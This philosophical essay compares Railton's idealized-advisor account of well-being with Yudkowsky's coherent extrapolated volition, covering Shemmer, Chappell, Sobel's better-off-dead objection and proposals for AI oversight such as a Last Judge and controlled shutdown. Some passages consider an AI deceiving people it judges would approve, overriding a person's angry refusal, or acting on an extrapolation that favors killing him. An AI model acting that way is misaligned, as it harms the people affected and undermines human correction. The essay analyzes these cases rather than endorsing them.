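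One could instead let A+ use everything he knows. Sobel distinguishes between what it is rational for someone to do, which depends on the information he has or could reasonably be expected to get, and what he has reason to do, which does not. If A's guess would have been right, it was still rational for him to look up the time, but he spent 1 and gained nothing from it. A theory of A's good can accept that, but it then has to give up the claim that looking up the time is good for A whatever he would have guessed.

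Tubert proposes a rule for A's other limits. A+ should accept what A can and can't do, and any of A's desires that don't depend on other desires. A craving for pickles is such a desire, and it gives A a reason to eat some. But if A wants to take the number 5 bus only because he mistakenly thinks it goes to the beach, where he wants to go, A+ can ignore his desire to take the bus. Under this rule, A+ takes account of A's palate and the squash player's temper, but not A's desire to drink from a glass whose contents he is wrong about. Tubert thinks this is part of what it means to give advice, since we wouldn't advise a friend to get to work on time by spreading her wings.

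The rule is harder to apply to limits that A could overcome. Someone who can't refuse a drink tonight may be able to in a year, and the laborer who can't follow a proof today could perhaps learn to. If A+ treated these limits as permanent, he would never want A to do anything about them. If he treats them as temporary, what he wants for A depends on how far ahead he looks. For example, he might want the laborer to join an evening class without wanting him to spend tonight on a theorem.

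### Shemmer's four readings

Shemmer thinks the formula needs a standard for A+ to follow as well as a list of things he must accept. A+ has to convert his wants for himself into wants for A, and Railton doesn't explain how. We can't just tell A+ to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

Shemmer instead requires that the procedure give a definite answer and that A+'s wants for A be reasonable. A+ must also respect A's autonomy, at least to the extent of wanting nothing for A that A+ couldn't in principle justify to A or to someone A has good reason to trust. Shemmer then considers four readings of Railton, which differ in what A+ supposes A to know. His example is a man about to drink what he thinks is gin but is actually bitter lemonade, which he dislikes.

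1. A+ wants A, with his present beliefs, not to want the drink. But A wants gin and thinks this is gin. If his desire vanished without any new information, it would be an inexplicable break in his psychology. A+ couldn't reasonably want that for him unless the drink would do him serious harm.
2. A+ supposes that A has all the information A+ has. A's change of desire now makes sense, but he has become the same as A+, and the formula was meant to keep their interests apart.
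3. A+ supposes only that A learns what A+ wants him to want. This gives A some explanation for changing his mind, but A+ still has no standard for deciding what to want for him.
4. A+ supposes that A learns what A+ wants him to want, and may want it only if it would then be rational for A to adopt the desire. There must be a justification that A, or someone he could reasonably trust, would be able to understand.

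Shemmer accepts only the reading that requires a justification. This reading works for the lemonade, because evidence could convince A of what is in the glass. It works less well when A+ relies on his own experience. Suppose A has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and A+ has tried vanilla and thinks it wonderful. Shemmer argues that tasting vanilla caused A+ to prefer it but does not justify A in preferring it, unless vanilla is a means to something A already wants. Even when a flavor is such a means, A+ may be unable to show it. For example, A may want to feel again the delight he once got from a certain ice cream. If A+ reports that mango produces exactly that delight, nobody can check that the two feelings are the same. Shemmer concludes that A+ can reasonably want for A only what follows from A's aims, or the aims he should have, together with publicly available information.

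Shemmer thinks this gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases, so he doesn't offer it as a defense of Railton. A man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but it makes him long for something subtler and less violent, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a good drama, and most of us would say it would have been better for him. According to Shemmer, no information the man could have had beforehand would have justified changing his mind, so A+ couldn't reasonably have wanted him to want the drama. Shemmer thinks we must give up either the theory or the intuition that the drama would have been better for him.

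### Whether A must be able to accept the verdict

Shemmer treats A+ as though he were advising A, but Railton only asks what A+ would want. We can want something for a person and still care how it happens. A father can want his daughter to enjoy school without wanting her to wake up tomorrow suddenly enthusiastic for no reason, and A+ can want A to lose interest in the lemonade by sniffing it. Shemmer replies that A already wants to be better informed, so we can discover that this would be good for him without consulting A+. But A can't investigate everything, and he doesn't know that this glass is worth sniffing.

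Shemmer also anticipates the objection that something could be good for A even if he could never come to want it. He answers that A+'s wants are supposed to determine what is good for A, so we can't explain those wants by saying that the thing is good for him. That explanation would be circular, but there are others. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink clear liquids because Lonnie is dehydrated and would soon feel better, and neither fact presupposes a view about what is good for Lonnie. A+ can cite similar facts about the filmgoer, who would sit through Bond wishing he were watching something else. Shemmer objects that a desire theory can't appeal to pleasure here, because it is meant to explain pleasure in terms of desire. But the wish the man would have in the cinema is itself a desire. He can say afterwards that he had a reason, in Sobel's sense, to see the drama all along, though it would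 not have been rational for him to choose it.

The limits Shemmer places on justification also seem too strict. A friend who has seen A leave the last five action films disappointed has evidence that other people can check. It doesn't prove that A will dislike this one, but people reasonably choose films on weaker evidence.

Shemmer's requirement has a stranger result when A is unwilling to believe the evidence. He imagines a man who hates gay people and whose informed self loses this hatred after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. Shemmer agrees that the actual man's life would probably go better without the hatred. But the man would conclude that his supposed informed self had been bewitched or had lost his mind, so A+ could not reasonably want him to change. The more evidence A's prejudices make him reject, the fewer changes A+ may want for him.

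Telling A what A+ wants can also bring back the conditional fallacy. Another of Hyun's characters, Mrs. Prideful, realizes she is dealing with someone far more rational than she is. This makes her so depressed that she loses all her ordinary concerns, including any wish to eat when she is hungry. Learning that her A+ wants her to have a snack might well have the same effect. Shemmer could answer that adopting the desire would still be rational for her, even if she was too depressed to do so. That answer is less convincing if the news has also taken away the aims that would have made adopting the desire rational.

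It is also unclear how anyone could receive such news. Wiland argues in *Good Advice and Rational Action* (2000) that we have no access to what our fully rational selves would advise and that people take advice only from other people. Shemmer assumes for the sake of argument that A could recognize a message as coming from a fully informed version of himself. If Wiland is right, that is a big assumption, and it is safer not to make A's good depend on what A could learn from A+.

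Shemmer's demand for a justification is more plausible when someone intends to act on A+'s verdict. Suppose the laborer would come to love mathematics, though nothing he wants now would lead him to it. A course might then be good for him even if no one could convince him of it. But a helper who spent the laborer's wages on the course would owe him a reason he could understand. Yudkowsky was designing a helper, and he included a measure of how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person.

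## How coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates one person

Yudkowsky called that measure distance. It is part of a procedure for working out what a person wants, and he called any such procedure a dynamic. In his description, the AI starts with a model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain. It adds whatever else it knows, such as which box holds the diamond, and arrives at an account of Fred's volition. In 2004 Yudkowsky could describe the middle of this process only as "something complicated". He also pointed out that anyone can call a process a volition-extrapolating dynamic, even one that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves.

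The process counts as extrapolation only if the imagined changes to Fred are the right ones. Some clauses in the definition of CEV concern agreement among many people, but others apply to Fred alone.

### The clauses that concern Fred alone

*Knew more* covers the case of the two boxes. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing Fred box A would not help him: Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, he would later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted the diamond and picked A only because he guessed it was there, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons agree in Fred's case, but they can conflict in others. Sidgwick's contented pig never regrets his life, although he might have refused it if he had foreseen it clearly. *Knew more* relies on what Fred would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was, so it doesn't depend on later regret.

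The *thought faster* clause improves Fred's reasoning. He might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would have shown him how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to include thinking better.

Neither change is sure to remove a wish that comes from hatred. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that the stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. Fred will eventually realize that no such beings exist, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will only get stronger. It also predicts that if he hated less, he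 would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition under the clause *were more the person he wished he were*. Yudkowsky would refuse to kill Steve for Fred in any case, but he is asking whether doing so would count as helping Fred.

Fred's horror proves little by itself, because if the AI had worked out what he would want if he hated more, it might have found a man who regretted letting Steve live. The AI has a reason to reduce the hatred because Fred, as he is now, wants to be rid of it. Railton's account of A+ makes no such adjustment. Fred-Plus would see through his own rationalizations and might give up the plan, but he might also go on hating Steve and want him dead. Unlike Railton's account, CEV therefore corrects for hatred in people who would like to be better, but not in someone who is content with his hatred. Yudkowsky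 thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, though he called his own reasoning on this point "worthless".

The clause *extrapolated as he wishes that extrapolated* lets Fred exclude some of his desires. The AI checks whether he wants a particular desire to count toward his volition before it works out what that volition is. If learning about snails had somehow given him an urge to count blades of grass, as in Chappell's objection to A+, he could disown the urge. But he would have to care where his desires came from, because the clause doesn't set a standard for which desires to exclude.

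This clause looks circular because perhaps only a wiser Fred can say which of his desires should count, but the AI must know what would make him wiser before it can consult him. Yudkowsky's solution is to extrapolate in rounds. The AI asks what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, extrapolates a Fred who is wiser in that sense, and asks again. The answers may eventually stop changing. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self", since it can't use Fred's volition before working out what it is.

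*Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay critical of CEV, argues that CEV has no theory of what allows something to become wiser through extrapolation. In one of its thought experiments, a robot vacuum is given more knowledge and computing time. This might make it clean better, but presumably wouldn't make it wise, so Fred must have something that the vacuum lacks. Yudkowsky can reply that Fred already has opinions about who is wise, and that the AI starts from those. But starting there doesn't guarantee that the later rounds will make Fred wiser by any standard we would recognize.

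### Spread, muddle and distance

The AI also has to judge how far to trust its result. Yudkowsky proposed three measures for this, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace with something more elegant.

Spread is unpredictability, so there is none if the AI can predict whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow. There is spread if the AI can only assign a 30% chance to his wanting one, because the answer depends on something random, unknown or too hard to compute. Extrapolating Fred's wish to be better can reduce spread or increase it. He may be unable to decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, although a nicer Fred would predictably move to Australia. But if he hasn't decided what kind of person he wants to be, that uncertainty may affect millions of other decisions.

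Muddle is self-contradiction within a person's volition, so knowing Fred perfectly wouldn't remove it. Fred's volition is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. It is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be bewildered to find box A empty.

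Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the present Fred, and how firm the steps leading to it were. His actual decision to take box A is "ground zero". His volition for box B is at a short distance, since he would readily agree once someone explained it. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious to him only after a lot of education and argument. Yudkowsky puts sparing Steve in this category, though he suspects we would call it short-distance if people routinely modified their own minds. The present Fred would find a long-distance volition incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

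Shemmer requires a justification that A could accept. This requirement is all or nothing, so his A+ could not want the man who hates gay people to change. Yudkowsky treats ease of explanation as a matter of degree. The man's present disbelief would add distance, which would weaken the case for acting on the change but not necessarily rule it out.

### How far an extrapolated self may steer

Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want a superintelligent machine's code to look like. Even with a crash course, Fred would need years to answer, because he would have to learn many new subjects and face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. But he would not want a machine to cover the solar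 system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Predicting that he would reject this is much easier than predicting what he would choose.

Yudkowsky built this difference into his rules for what the AI may do. Spread, muddle and distance all weaken the case for acting on a volition, but they weaken the case for bringing something about much more than they weaken the case for preventing it. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

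Yudkowsky gives an example in which there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky demands much more predictability and agreement than an ordinary expected-value calculation would before the AI acts on a positive recommendation that nobody can understand. In such a calculation, an 80% chance of something hugely valuable would normally justify a great deal of cheesecake. He also considers how much of the future an action rules out. Protecting cheesecakes leaves people free to live almost any way they like, whereas filling their lives with cheesecake pushes them toward one narrow kind of future.

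Yudkowsky handles the tension between an ideal self and an actual one by giving an extrapolated self less power to steer the AI as it gets further from the present Fred. A Fred who has merely learned that the diamond is in box B may direct the AI to that box, but one whom the present Fred couldn't understand should mostly be limited to warning that Fred will predictably regret something. Railton's A+, by contrast, determines what is good for A however strange A+ has become, provided that he considers A's situation as it is.

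A warning can still change someone's life completely. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the ordinary practices that later generations might regard as crimes. If our distant selves objected to schools, abolishing them would transform everyone's childhood. His rule partly allows for this by requiring more agreement to rule out a larger part of the future, so abolishing schools would need more agreement than protecting a cheesecake. But the essay gives no way to measure how much of the future a prohibition rules out, so the AI can't tell how strong the objection has to be.

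The AI also doesn't always need Fred's consent. Yudkowsky held human helpers to a stricter standard. A friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate one another unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Yudkowsky did not want a powerful genie to follow the same rule. If the genie explained why Fred's wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred angrily ordered it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

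The exception makes sense only if the genie can extrapolate Fred better than a friend can. A machine that was wrong about this would interfere as people do, but with far more power. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed that when spread and muddle become too great, an AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. This safeguard works only if the AI can tell when its extrapolation has become unreliable.

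### Running the model again

In 2004 Yudkowsky described extrapolating an example person, Fred, as if someone were going to operate on him. The AI would estimate what would happen if it added new knowledge to Fred's mind, had him think for a year, or watched his opinions change as he grew up over fifty years. Yudkowsky later described extrapolation more abstractly in a comment on an essay by crazy88 and Muehlhauser.

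His aim in the comment was a procedure that a computer could at least approximate. He compared it to programming a computer to play chess. It doesn't help to tell the programmer that the computer should make wise and well-informed moves. But a computable test for whether a position is a win, combined with a search through possible moves, specifies perfect play. No computer of the time could complete that search, but programmers could start looking for good approximations. For a person, the corresponding procedure is roughly this:

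1. Observe the person and build a model that accurately predicts his decisions. An accurate model of A predicts that he will drink the bleach.
2. Separate what the model values for its own sake from what it believes about the world. Whether a real mind can be divided in this way is a difficult question.
3. Replace the person's beliefs with the AI's. The AI knows that the glass contains bleach.
4. Run the model again. A still values water, so the revised model no longer chooses the glass.
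5. Give the revised model an accurate model of the original person, so that it can predict what he would actually experience and how he would react.

The last step serves much the same purpose as Railton's requirement that A+ consider A in A's actual condition. Without that step, the revised model might recommend the expensive wine that A can't tell from a cheap one. With an accurate model of A, it can predict that he wouldn't enjoy the expensive wine any more than the cheap one. But like A+ in the cinema case, it still needs a rule for which of its own knowledge to set aside.

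A model that predicts someone's decisions may not be suitable for extrapolating their volition. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* uses the example of a Twitter imitator to ask what kind of model captures the part of a person that extrapolation should amplify. A program might predict someone's posts from their habits of phrasing without containing anything that would produce better judgment if it were given more knowledge. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of a human to be very messy, and said that turning it into consistent advice would take more than adding knowledge or running it forward in time.

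For that reason he doubted that his proposal fitted either category in crazy88 and Muehlhauser's essay. They had classed CEV as extrapolation rather than idealization, but their definition of extrapolation sounded to him like surgery followed by prediction. He preferred to speak of "construing" a volition, which does not specify what the AI does with its model of the person.

### A path from Fred and a finished A+

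Even so, Railton defines A+ by his perfections, regardless of how A came to have them, while Yudkowsky starts with Fred and needs a reason for each change he makes to him. Railton did suggest reaching A+ by a series of small changes, but if their order affects the result, there may be no single answer to what A+ wants. Yudkowsky would count this as spread. The AI could then keep both possibilities open for Fred, or act only on what the different versions of him had in common.

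An extrapolation can also stop before it has corrected all of a person's false beliefs. To know which box Fred wants, the AI needs to change only one of his beliefs, and it doesn't matter if the extrapolated Fred is still wrong about celestial beings. The idealization that produces A+ can't stop early, because if A+ were still ignorant of anything, Railton's account might imply that something is good for A when it isn't.

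Mistakes also matter differently, because Railton was defining A's good, while an AI using CEV only has to find out what that good is. One clear counterexample refutes a definition, but a method can be useful without being exact. A thermometer that reads half a degree too high is still useful for deciding whether a child has a fever. But defining temperature as whatever that thermometer shows would be wrong, however small the error.

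How much error is tolerable in an AI's estimate of what someone wants depends on how the AI uses it. A mistake about whether Fred wants to go on living is harder to correct than one about which juice he wants. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. He would have let programmers switch the AI off at that stage but not change its conclusions. The judge could catch a catastrophe but would find it much harder to notice a small, persistent bias in the AI's estimate of what people wanted.

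Railton also treats A+ partly as a way of discovering what is good for A, which blurs the contrast between definition and discovery. The facts in the reduction basis make clear liquids good for Lonnie, and Lonnie-Plus's wants reflect those facts. In a footnote, Railton compares idealizing someone to taking a measurement that disturbs what it measures. Giving A so much information may alter his psychology and therefore his interests. Railton notes that even asking people about their ordinary preferences tends to affect their answers, and says the account needs a "perturbation theory" to correct for such effects. On this view, a strange verdict from A+ might be a product of the idealization rather than a truth about A's good.

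Yudkowsky also gives a definition in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on Arbital, the reference website where he set out his later views. He identifies what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating that person's mind. He compares this to counting apples. Someone can miscount six apples on a table, and a pill that made him see seven would not add an apple. Similarly, a pill that made him approve of murder would not make murder right, because "right", when he uses the word, refers to the extrapolation of the mind he has now. Yudkowsky names Railton's theory among the closest antecedents, though Railton used A+ to explain only what is good for a person and gave a separate account of what is morally right.

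If that definition is correct, an AI using CEV can go wrong in two ways. It may make mistakes in calculating the extrapolation, as a person may miscount apples. Or its programmers may have told it to calculate the wrong thing, perhaps by leaving out Fred's wish to hate less. More computing power helps with mistakes in the calculation, but if the instructions are wrong, it only gets the AI closer to the wrong answer.

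### The initial dynamic

To deal with wrong instructions, Yudkowsky made CEV an initial dynamic, a first procedure that may rewrite or replace itself. The programmers write a version good enough to answer complex questions about what people want. The AI then uses it to work out what procedure people would want instead. That might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, or something that involves no extrapolation. crazy88 and Muehlhauser cite Nick Tarleton's explanation that the AI extrapolates once and acts on the result, which could be a set of goals for a superintelligence.

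The programmers therefore don't have to get every clause right, but they do have to avoid mistakes that prevent their own correction. If they gave too much weight to Fred's present hatred, an extrapolated Fred might approve of a procedure that preserved it, and each new version of the procedure could repeat the mistake. Yudkowsky recognized that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different procedures, each best by its own standard. This didn't trouble him much, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But if the extrapolated people have come to approve of a bad outcome, the procedure can't be relied on to detect it.

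Within two days of first writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement and influence, including the one about cheesecake, might make it too hard to change the programmers' original design. He reclassified them as "auxiliary dynamics" of a good society, which people could choose later, and said they might appear in the initial dynamic only if they didn't get in the way. Elsewhere in the essay he still suggests that medium-distance wishes should not conflict with "long-distance vetoes", so he hadn't given up the idea. But the restraint on distant selves is no longer a fixed part of the proposal, and it could be missing from the first round, when the programmers have had the least opportunity to discover their mistakes.

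One could fix certain limits in advance. *Position* (2026) proposes basic requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness for AI. It objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If the AI concluded that people would, on reflection, approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive them. The paper's honesty requirement would forbid this even if people would approve. Yudkowsky refused to write such guarantees into the initial dynamic. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

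The case for building in accuracy is strong, because an AI that is wrong about the diamond can't extrapolate even the simplest version of Fred. *Position* makes this point and adds that we can check an AI's accuracy against the world today, which we can't do with an extrapolated volition. However, the paper grants that an extrapolated volition might not include honesty, so a fixed rule requiring it could sometimes override what Fred would want on reflection. That is a fault only if one trusts the extrapolation more than the rule, and nobody has yet carried out an extrapolation that could justify that trust.

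### The later restatement

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* simplifies the list of changes. The AI asks what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or a greater ability to modify themselves. A milder example than Fred's hatred of Steve is someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes that his motives are good. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would discover how bitter he felt toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

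This version no longer lists the person's wish to be better as a separate condition. Self-knowledge is enough to change the mind of the man who objects to green shoes, but it might not be enough for someone who understands his hatred and can't get rid of it. Self-control could help him, though according to the page this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. The list also has no counterpart to distance. Someone who knows everything a superintelligence knows and thinks as fast as it does is far from any present Fred, and seems much closer to A+ than the man who has only learned which box to ask for.

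The Arbital page is also more cautious about when to try CEV, describing it as something to do with an extremely advanced AI if the developers are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal. It recommends that a first project build an AI for limited tasks and leave CEV for a later one. Even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" may be too complicated and too dependent on values to write out formally, so the designers might first need an AI that could learn what they meant by such instructions.

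The page offers a simple check on the result. If a friend asks for orange juice and the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, bringing it to him isn't helpful, and no theory of volition should persuade us that it is. If an extrapolation failed to find a wish to avoid poison, we would have reason to suspect the procedure before drawing conclusions about the friend. This check can expose crude mistakes, but it is little use for the long-distance volitions that the present person can't understand.

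*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on using AI to support human flourishing, treats CEV as a forerunner but doesn't assume that anyone can extrapolate flourishing to a coherent endpoint. It focuses on more immediate goals and on the many people and organizations that will shape AI. Yudkowsky raised a separate doubt in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. He wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans at their present level of intelligence to attempt, even if they had a long time to think about it.

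## How A+'s own condition can distort his judgment of A

Railton's A+ and Yudkowsky's extrapolated Fred both have to judge a life that they don't lead. A+ may know every fact about A and still judge A's life unfairly, by using his own condition, which is better than A's in many ways, as the standard. Two objections rely on this, one that began as a puzzle in a philosophy class and one from Sobel's 1994 paper. In both, A+ may want A dead because A falls so far short of him.

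### The man who never wanted to decline

In *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, Chappell describes a case raised in class by someone he calls Dave. A's strongest desire is that his mental powers never decline, and if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was before, he wants to die. Chappell regards this as an extreme version of the common preference to die rather than succumb to Alzheimer's disease. Becoming A+ need not remove the desire, because it doesn't rest on a false belief and instrumental rationality concerns only how to fulfill it.

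As Railton asks, A+ now considers what he would want himself to want if he were in A's actual condition. For A+, that would mean a catastrophic loss of intelligence, and he wants above all not to survive such a loss. He therefore wants A to want to die, and Railton's formula implies that death is good for A, even though A is as clever as he has ever been. Railton has A+ imagine himself in A's circumstances so that A+'s needs won't replace A's, as they do in the cinema case. Here that step causes the problem, because A+ imagines being in A's condition as a decline from his own.

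The philosopher Liz Harman suggested a way to repair this. A and A+ would both say "I want never to be less intelligent than I was," but A's wish concerns A's earlier intelligence, while A+'s wish concerns A+'s. Similarly, two people who both want to sleep in "my own bed" want different beds. Harman proposed that when we turn A into A+, we should preserve what A's wish refers to instead of its wording. A+ then wants only to be no less intelligent than A. When he imagines being in A's place, he imagines being exactly as intelligent as A, so he has no reason to want to die.

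This solves the puzzle, but A+'s wish should be that A never fall below a level he has already reached, rather than below his present level. Suppose we score A's present intelligence at 100, and A+ wishes that A never fall below 100. A then studies for years, reaches 120, and drops to 110 after an illness. A has declined by his own standard, but A+'s wish is still satisfied.

Harman's repair also depends on A already having the desire. If A+ became so attached to his new powers that he came to wish never to lose them, A would have no earlier version of that wish that we could consult to find out what it should refer to. This matters because Railton seems to allow A+ to acquire new ultimate desires.

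Chappell preferred a different repair, which he also credited to Harman, at least in outline. We ask A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is in A's condition and always has been, rather than what he would want if he were to find himself in it. If an English speaker imagines waking up tomorrow able to speak only Finnish, he imagines being unable to talk to his family. If he supposes instead that he is a Finn who has spoken Finnish since childhood, he has no such loss to imagine. Likewise, an A+ who supposes that he has always been A has no decline to imagine. His wish never to decline now gives him a reason to look after the mind he has, and Chappell imagines him concluding that he should perhaps take a logic course.

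### Whether A+ can coherently suppose that he is A

A commenter on Chappell's post thought this supposition was ill-defined. A's condition includes not being A+, so it seems contradictory for A+ to suppose that he is in that condition while still thinking like A+.

The contradiction disappears if we separate the person who is supposing from the person he supposes himself to be. A doctor can work out what he should do about a rash if he had never studied medicine. He can use his medical knowledge to identify the rash and decide what would help, but not to conclude that he could safely treat himself, because he is supposing that he has no training. Under Chappell's rule, A+ may likewise use any fact in his reasoning, but he may not infer from it that he *knows* the fact.

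In the case of the glass, the rule requires A+ to suppose, "This glass holds bleach, and I don't know that it does." A could never sensibly say this, because he would be claiming not to know what he had just asserted. But it is true of A, and A+ can suppose it without contradiction. He can also use flawless logic to conclude that he ought to study logic. The supposition is still incomplete without a rule about which facts A+ should ignore altogether.

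Supposing something may not be enough to change what A+ wants. The wish never to decline is easy to deal with, because once A+ supposes that he has always been A, he can infer that he hasn't declined. But other reactions don't depend on an inference. A rich man can suppose that he has always been poor, work out everything that follows, and still shudder at the thought of living in one room, because his reaction comes from the life he actually leads. A+'s full powers of imagination might let him overcome such a reaction, but they might also make the contrast with his own life more vivid.

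Neither repair changes the verdict if A really has declined. A man who wanted to die if he lost his intelligence, and who still wants this after losing some of it, has a desire that applies to his actual condition. If he develops severe dementia, he may no longer have that desire, and we would have to decide whether his earlier wish still counts. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, a paper on people with Alzheimer's disease, argues that appealing to a person's past desires is a misguided way to determine what is good for her. That dispute is about which of A's own desires should count, whereas the verdict in Dave's case depends on a decline that A never suffered.

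### The better-off-dead objection

Sobel's objection applies even if A has no unusual wishes. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser describe it, A+ has experienced a kind of perfection and might conclude that A would be better off dead because he is so limited. They compare A+ to someone imagining his own life after an accident that causes severe mental damage. He may be unable to judge that life objectively because he can't help comparing it with his life before the accident. Seeing how much worse it is, he may fail to notice that it is still quite good.

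Sobel worries that A+ might recommend death because A's condition is so much worse than his own, even when nothing in A's life calls for it. crazy88 and Muehlhauser accept that death may sometimes be good for a person, so A+ could sometimes be right to recommend it. A+'s greater knowledge can also give him reason to recommend against it. A commenter on Chappell's post imagines that A wants to kill himself, while A+ knows that A would be very happy if he got over his depression. Chappell agrees that suicide would not best fulfill the desires of someone who cares about his future happiness.

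crazy88 and Muehlhauser think that the objection applies equally to personal CEV, the extrapolation of one person's volition. An AI might extrapolate someone, find that the result favored killing the original, and treat this as what the original wanted. A philosopher can give up a theory that has such an implication, but an AI might act on it.

A numerical example shows where A+ goes wrong. Suppose that A's life scores 40, A+'s life scores 100, and death scores 0, so A should go on living. Now suppose that A+ measures everything from his own level and feels losses more strongly than gains. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky suggested that the objection might arise from this tendency. He drew on prospect theory, a behavioral economics account of how people evaluate outcomes relative to their current position. A loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, so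 we can multiply losses by 2.25.

A's life is 60 below A+'s, so it scores 2.25 × (40 − 100) = −135. If death stays at 0, A+ will think that A is much better off dead. But death is an even larger loss from A+'s level. If A+ scores it the same way, it comes to 2.25 × (0 − 100) = −225, and A's life is again better than death. A larger multiplier doesn't change the order. If losses counted ten times, A's life would score −600 and death −1,000. Loss aversion therefore produces Sobel's result in this example only if A+ also exempts death from the comparison.

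He might understandably do so because he imagines living A's life while remembering his own and feeling the loss every day, whereas he would feel nothing if he were dead. He could be right about himself, because life at A's level might be worse than nothing for someone who remembered being A+. But he would be wrong about A, who has no such memories. The −135 then measures the misery A+ would feel in A's life, and A's own score is still 40.

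### When consistent scoring is not enough

Scoring death as a loss works in that example because each life has a single score. The result can change if A+ scores different parts of a life separately. Suppose A's score of 40 is 80 from pleasures such as the suspense of watching a match, minus 40 from worries about the future. A+ has neither, since he already knows who will win and what will happen. His 100 comes entirely from a depth of understanding that A lacks.

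From A+'s position, living as A means losing his understanding, which counts as −225. He gains suspense worth 80, which is not magnified because it is a gain. He also gains worry worth −40, which is magnified to −90 because it is a loss. The total is −235. Death scores −225, since it takes away his understanding without adding suspense or worry. A+ therefore concludes that A is slightly better off dead, even though he applies the same rule to life and death.

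If A scores the same options from his own level, he gets a very different answer. Staying alive changes nothing and scores 0. Death takes away 80 worth of pleasure, which counts as −180, and 40 worth of worry, which counts as +40, for a total of −140. A's life is the same in both calculations, but his pleasures count for less in A+'s because A+ doesn't already have them.

A+ could also rate A's life below death without being loss averse. After long acquaintance with deeper things, he might come to think that suspense is worth nothing. He would then score A's life at 0 − 40 = −40, without comparing it with his own. This version of the objection is harder to answer, because A+ no longer makes a mistake about gains and losses but simply cares about different things.

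A full information account is supposed to find out what is good for A by consulting informed desires, and A+ has those desires. So if we want to say that A+'s verdict is biased and that A's pleasures are really worth 80, we need another source for the 80. One possibility is A's own ultimate desires. Chappell treats a divergence between these and A+'s verdict as a sign that the idealization has gone wrong, and says that Dave's case is an example. But if we apply that test every time, A+ can never correct an ultimate desire.

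A less drastic remedy would be the perturbation theory Railton wanted, which would correct for the effects of idealizing someone. Contempt for ordinary pleasures could be one of those effects. Facts about A, such as how much he enjoys the match and how readily he would lose interest in it, might show that A+'s contempt comes from his new powers and has no basis in A. But Railton didn't supply the theory, and without it we can't always tell whether A+ has become biased or noticed something A missed.

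### Replies from 2012

The first of Yudkowsky's two suggestions in his comment on the essay was to evaluate outcomes instead of gains and losses. He argued that an AI would have to do this anyway, because experimenters can reliably manipulate people's sense of gain and loss to produce circular preferences. Suppose one job offers 10 points more in pay and another offers 10 points more in free time. Someone in either job would gain 10 points by switching but feel the loss as 10 × 2.25 = 22.5, so he prefers whichever job he already has. An AI can't rank the jobs consistently from these preferences unless it removes the effect of the starting point.

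If A+ evaluates outcomes, A's life scores 40 again however A+ divides it up, because 80 minus 40 is still 40. This reply therefore deals with both calculations that rely on loss aversion. It doesn't help if A+ gives suspense a score of 0, because a perfectly consistent set of values can still leave out everything that makes A's life worth living.

Yudkowsky's other suggestion was to give the idealized self an accurate model of the original person, which is the last step of his procedure for construing a volition. The idealized self would then recognize that A would experience improvements in his life as large and joyful gains. If A's life rises from 40 to 60, A is delighted to be 20 points better off, although he is still far below A+. Yudkowsky thought Sobel's objection would probably not arise with both changes.

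Accurate predictions prevent A+ from attributing his own misery to A, but they don't determine how much A's feelings should count. A man who spent his life in a pleasant stupor would also say he was happy, and an A+ with a perfect model of him could predict his contentment and still think little of it. We would want A+ to be able to question that man's life without dismissing A's enjoyment of a football match, but he would need more than an accurate model to judge the two cases differently.

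Another commenter thought Sobel had misunderstood what an idealized self would want. If A+ finds A's life unbearably limited, he should want to "uplift the ordinary human to its own level" rather than kill him. The commenter added that this must always be possible, because we already did it once when we created the idealized self.

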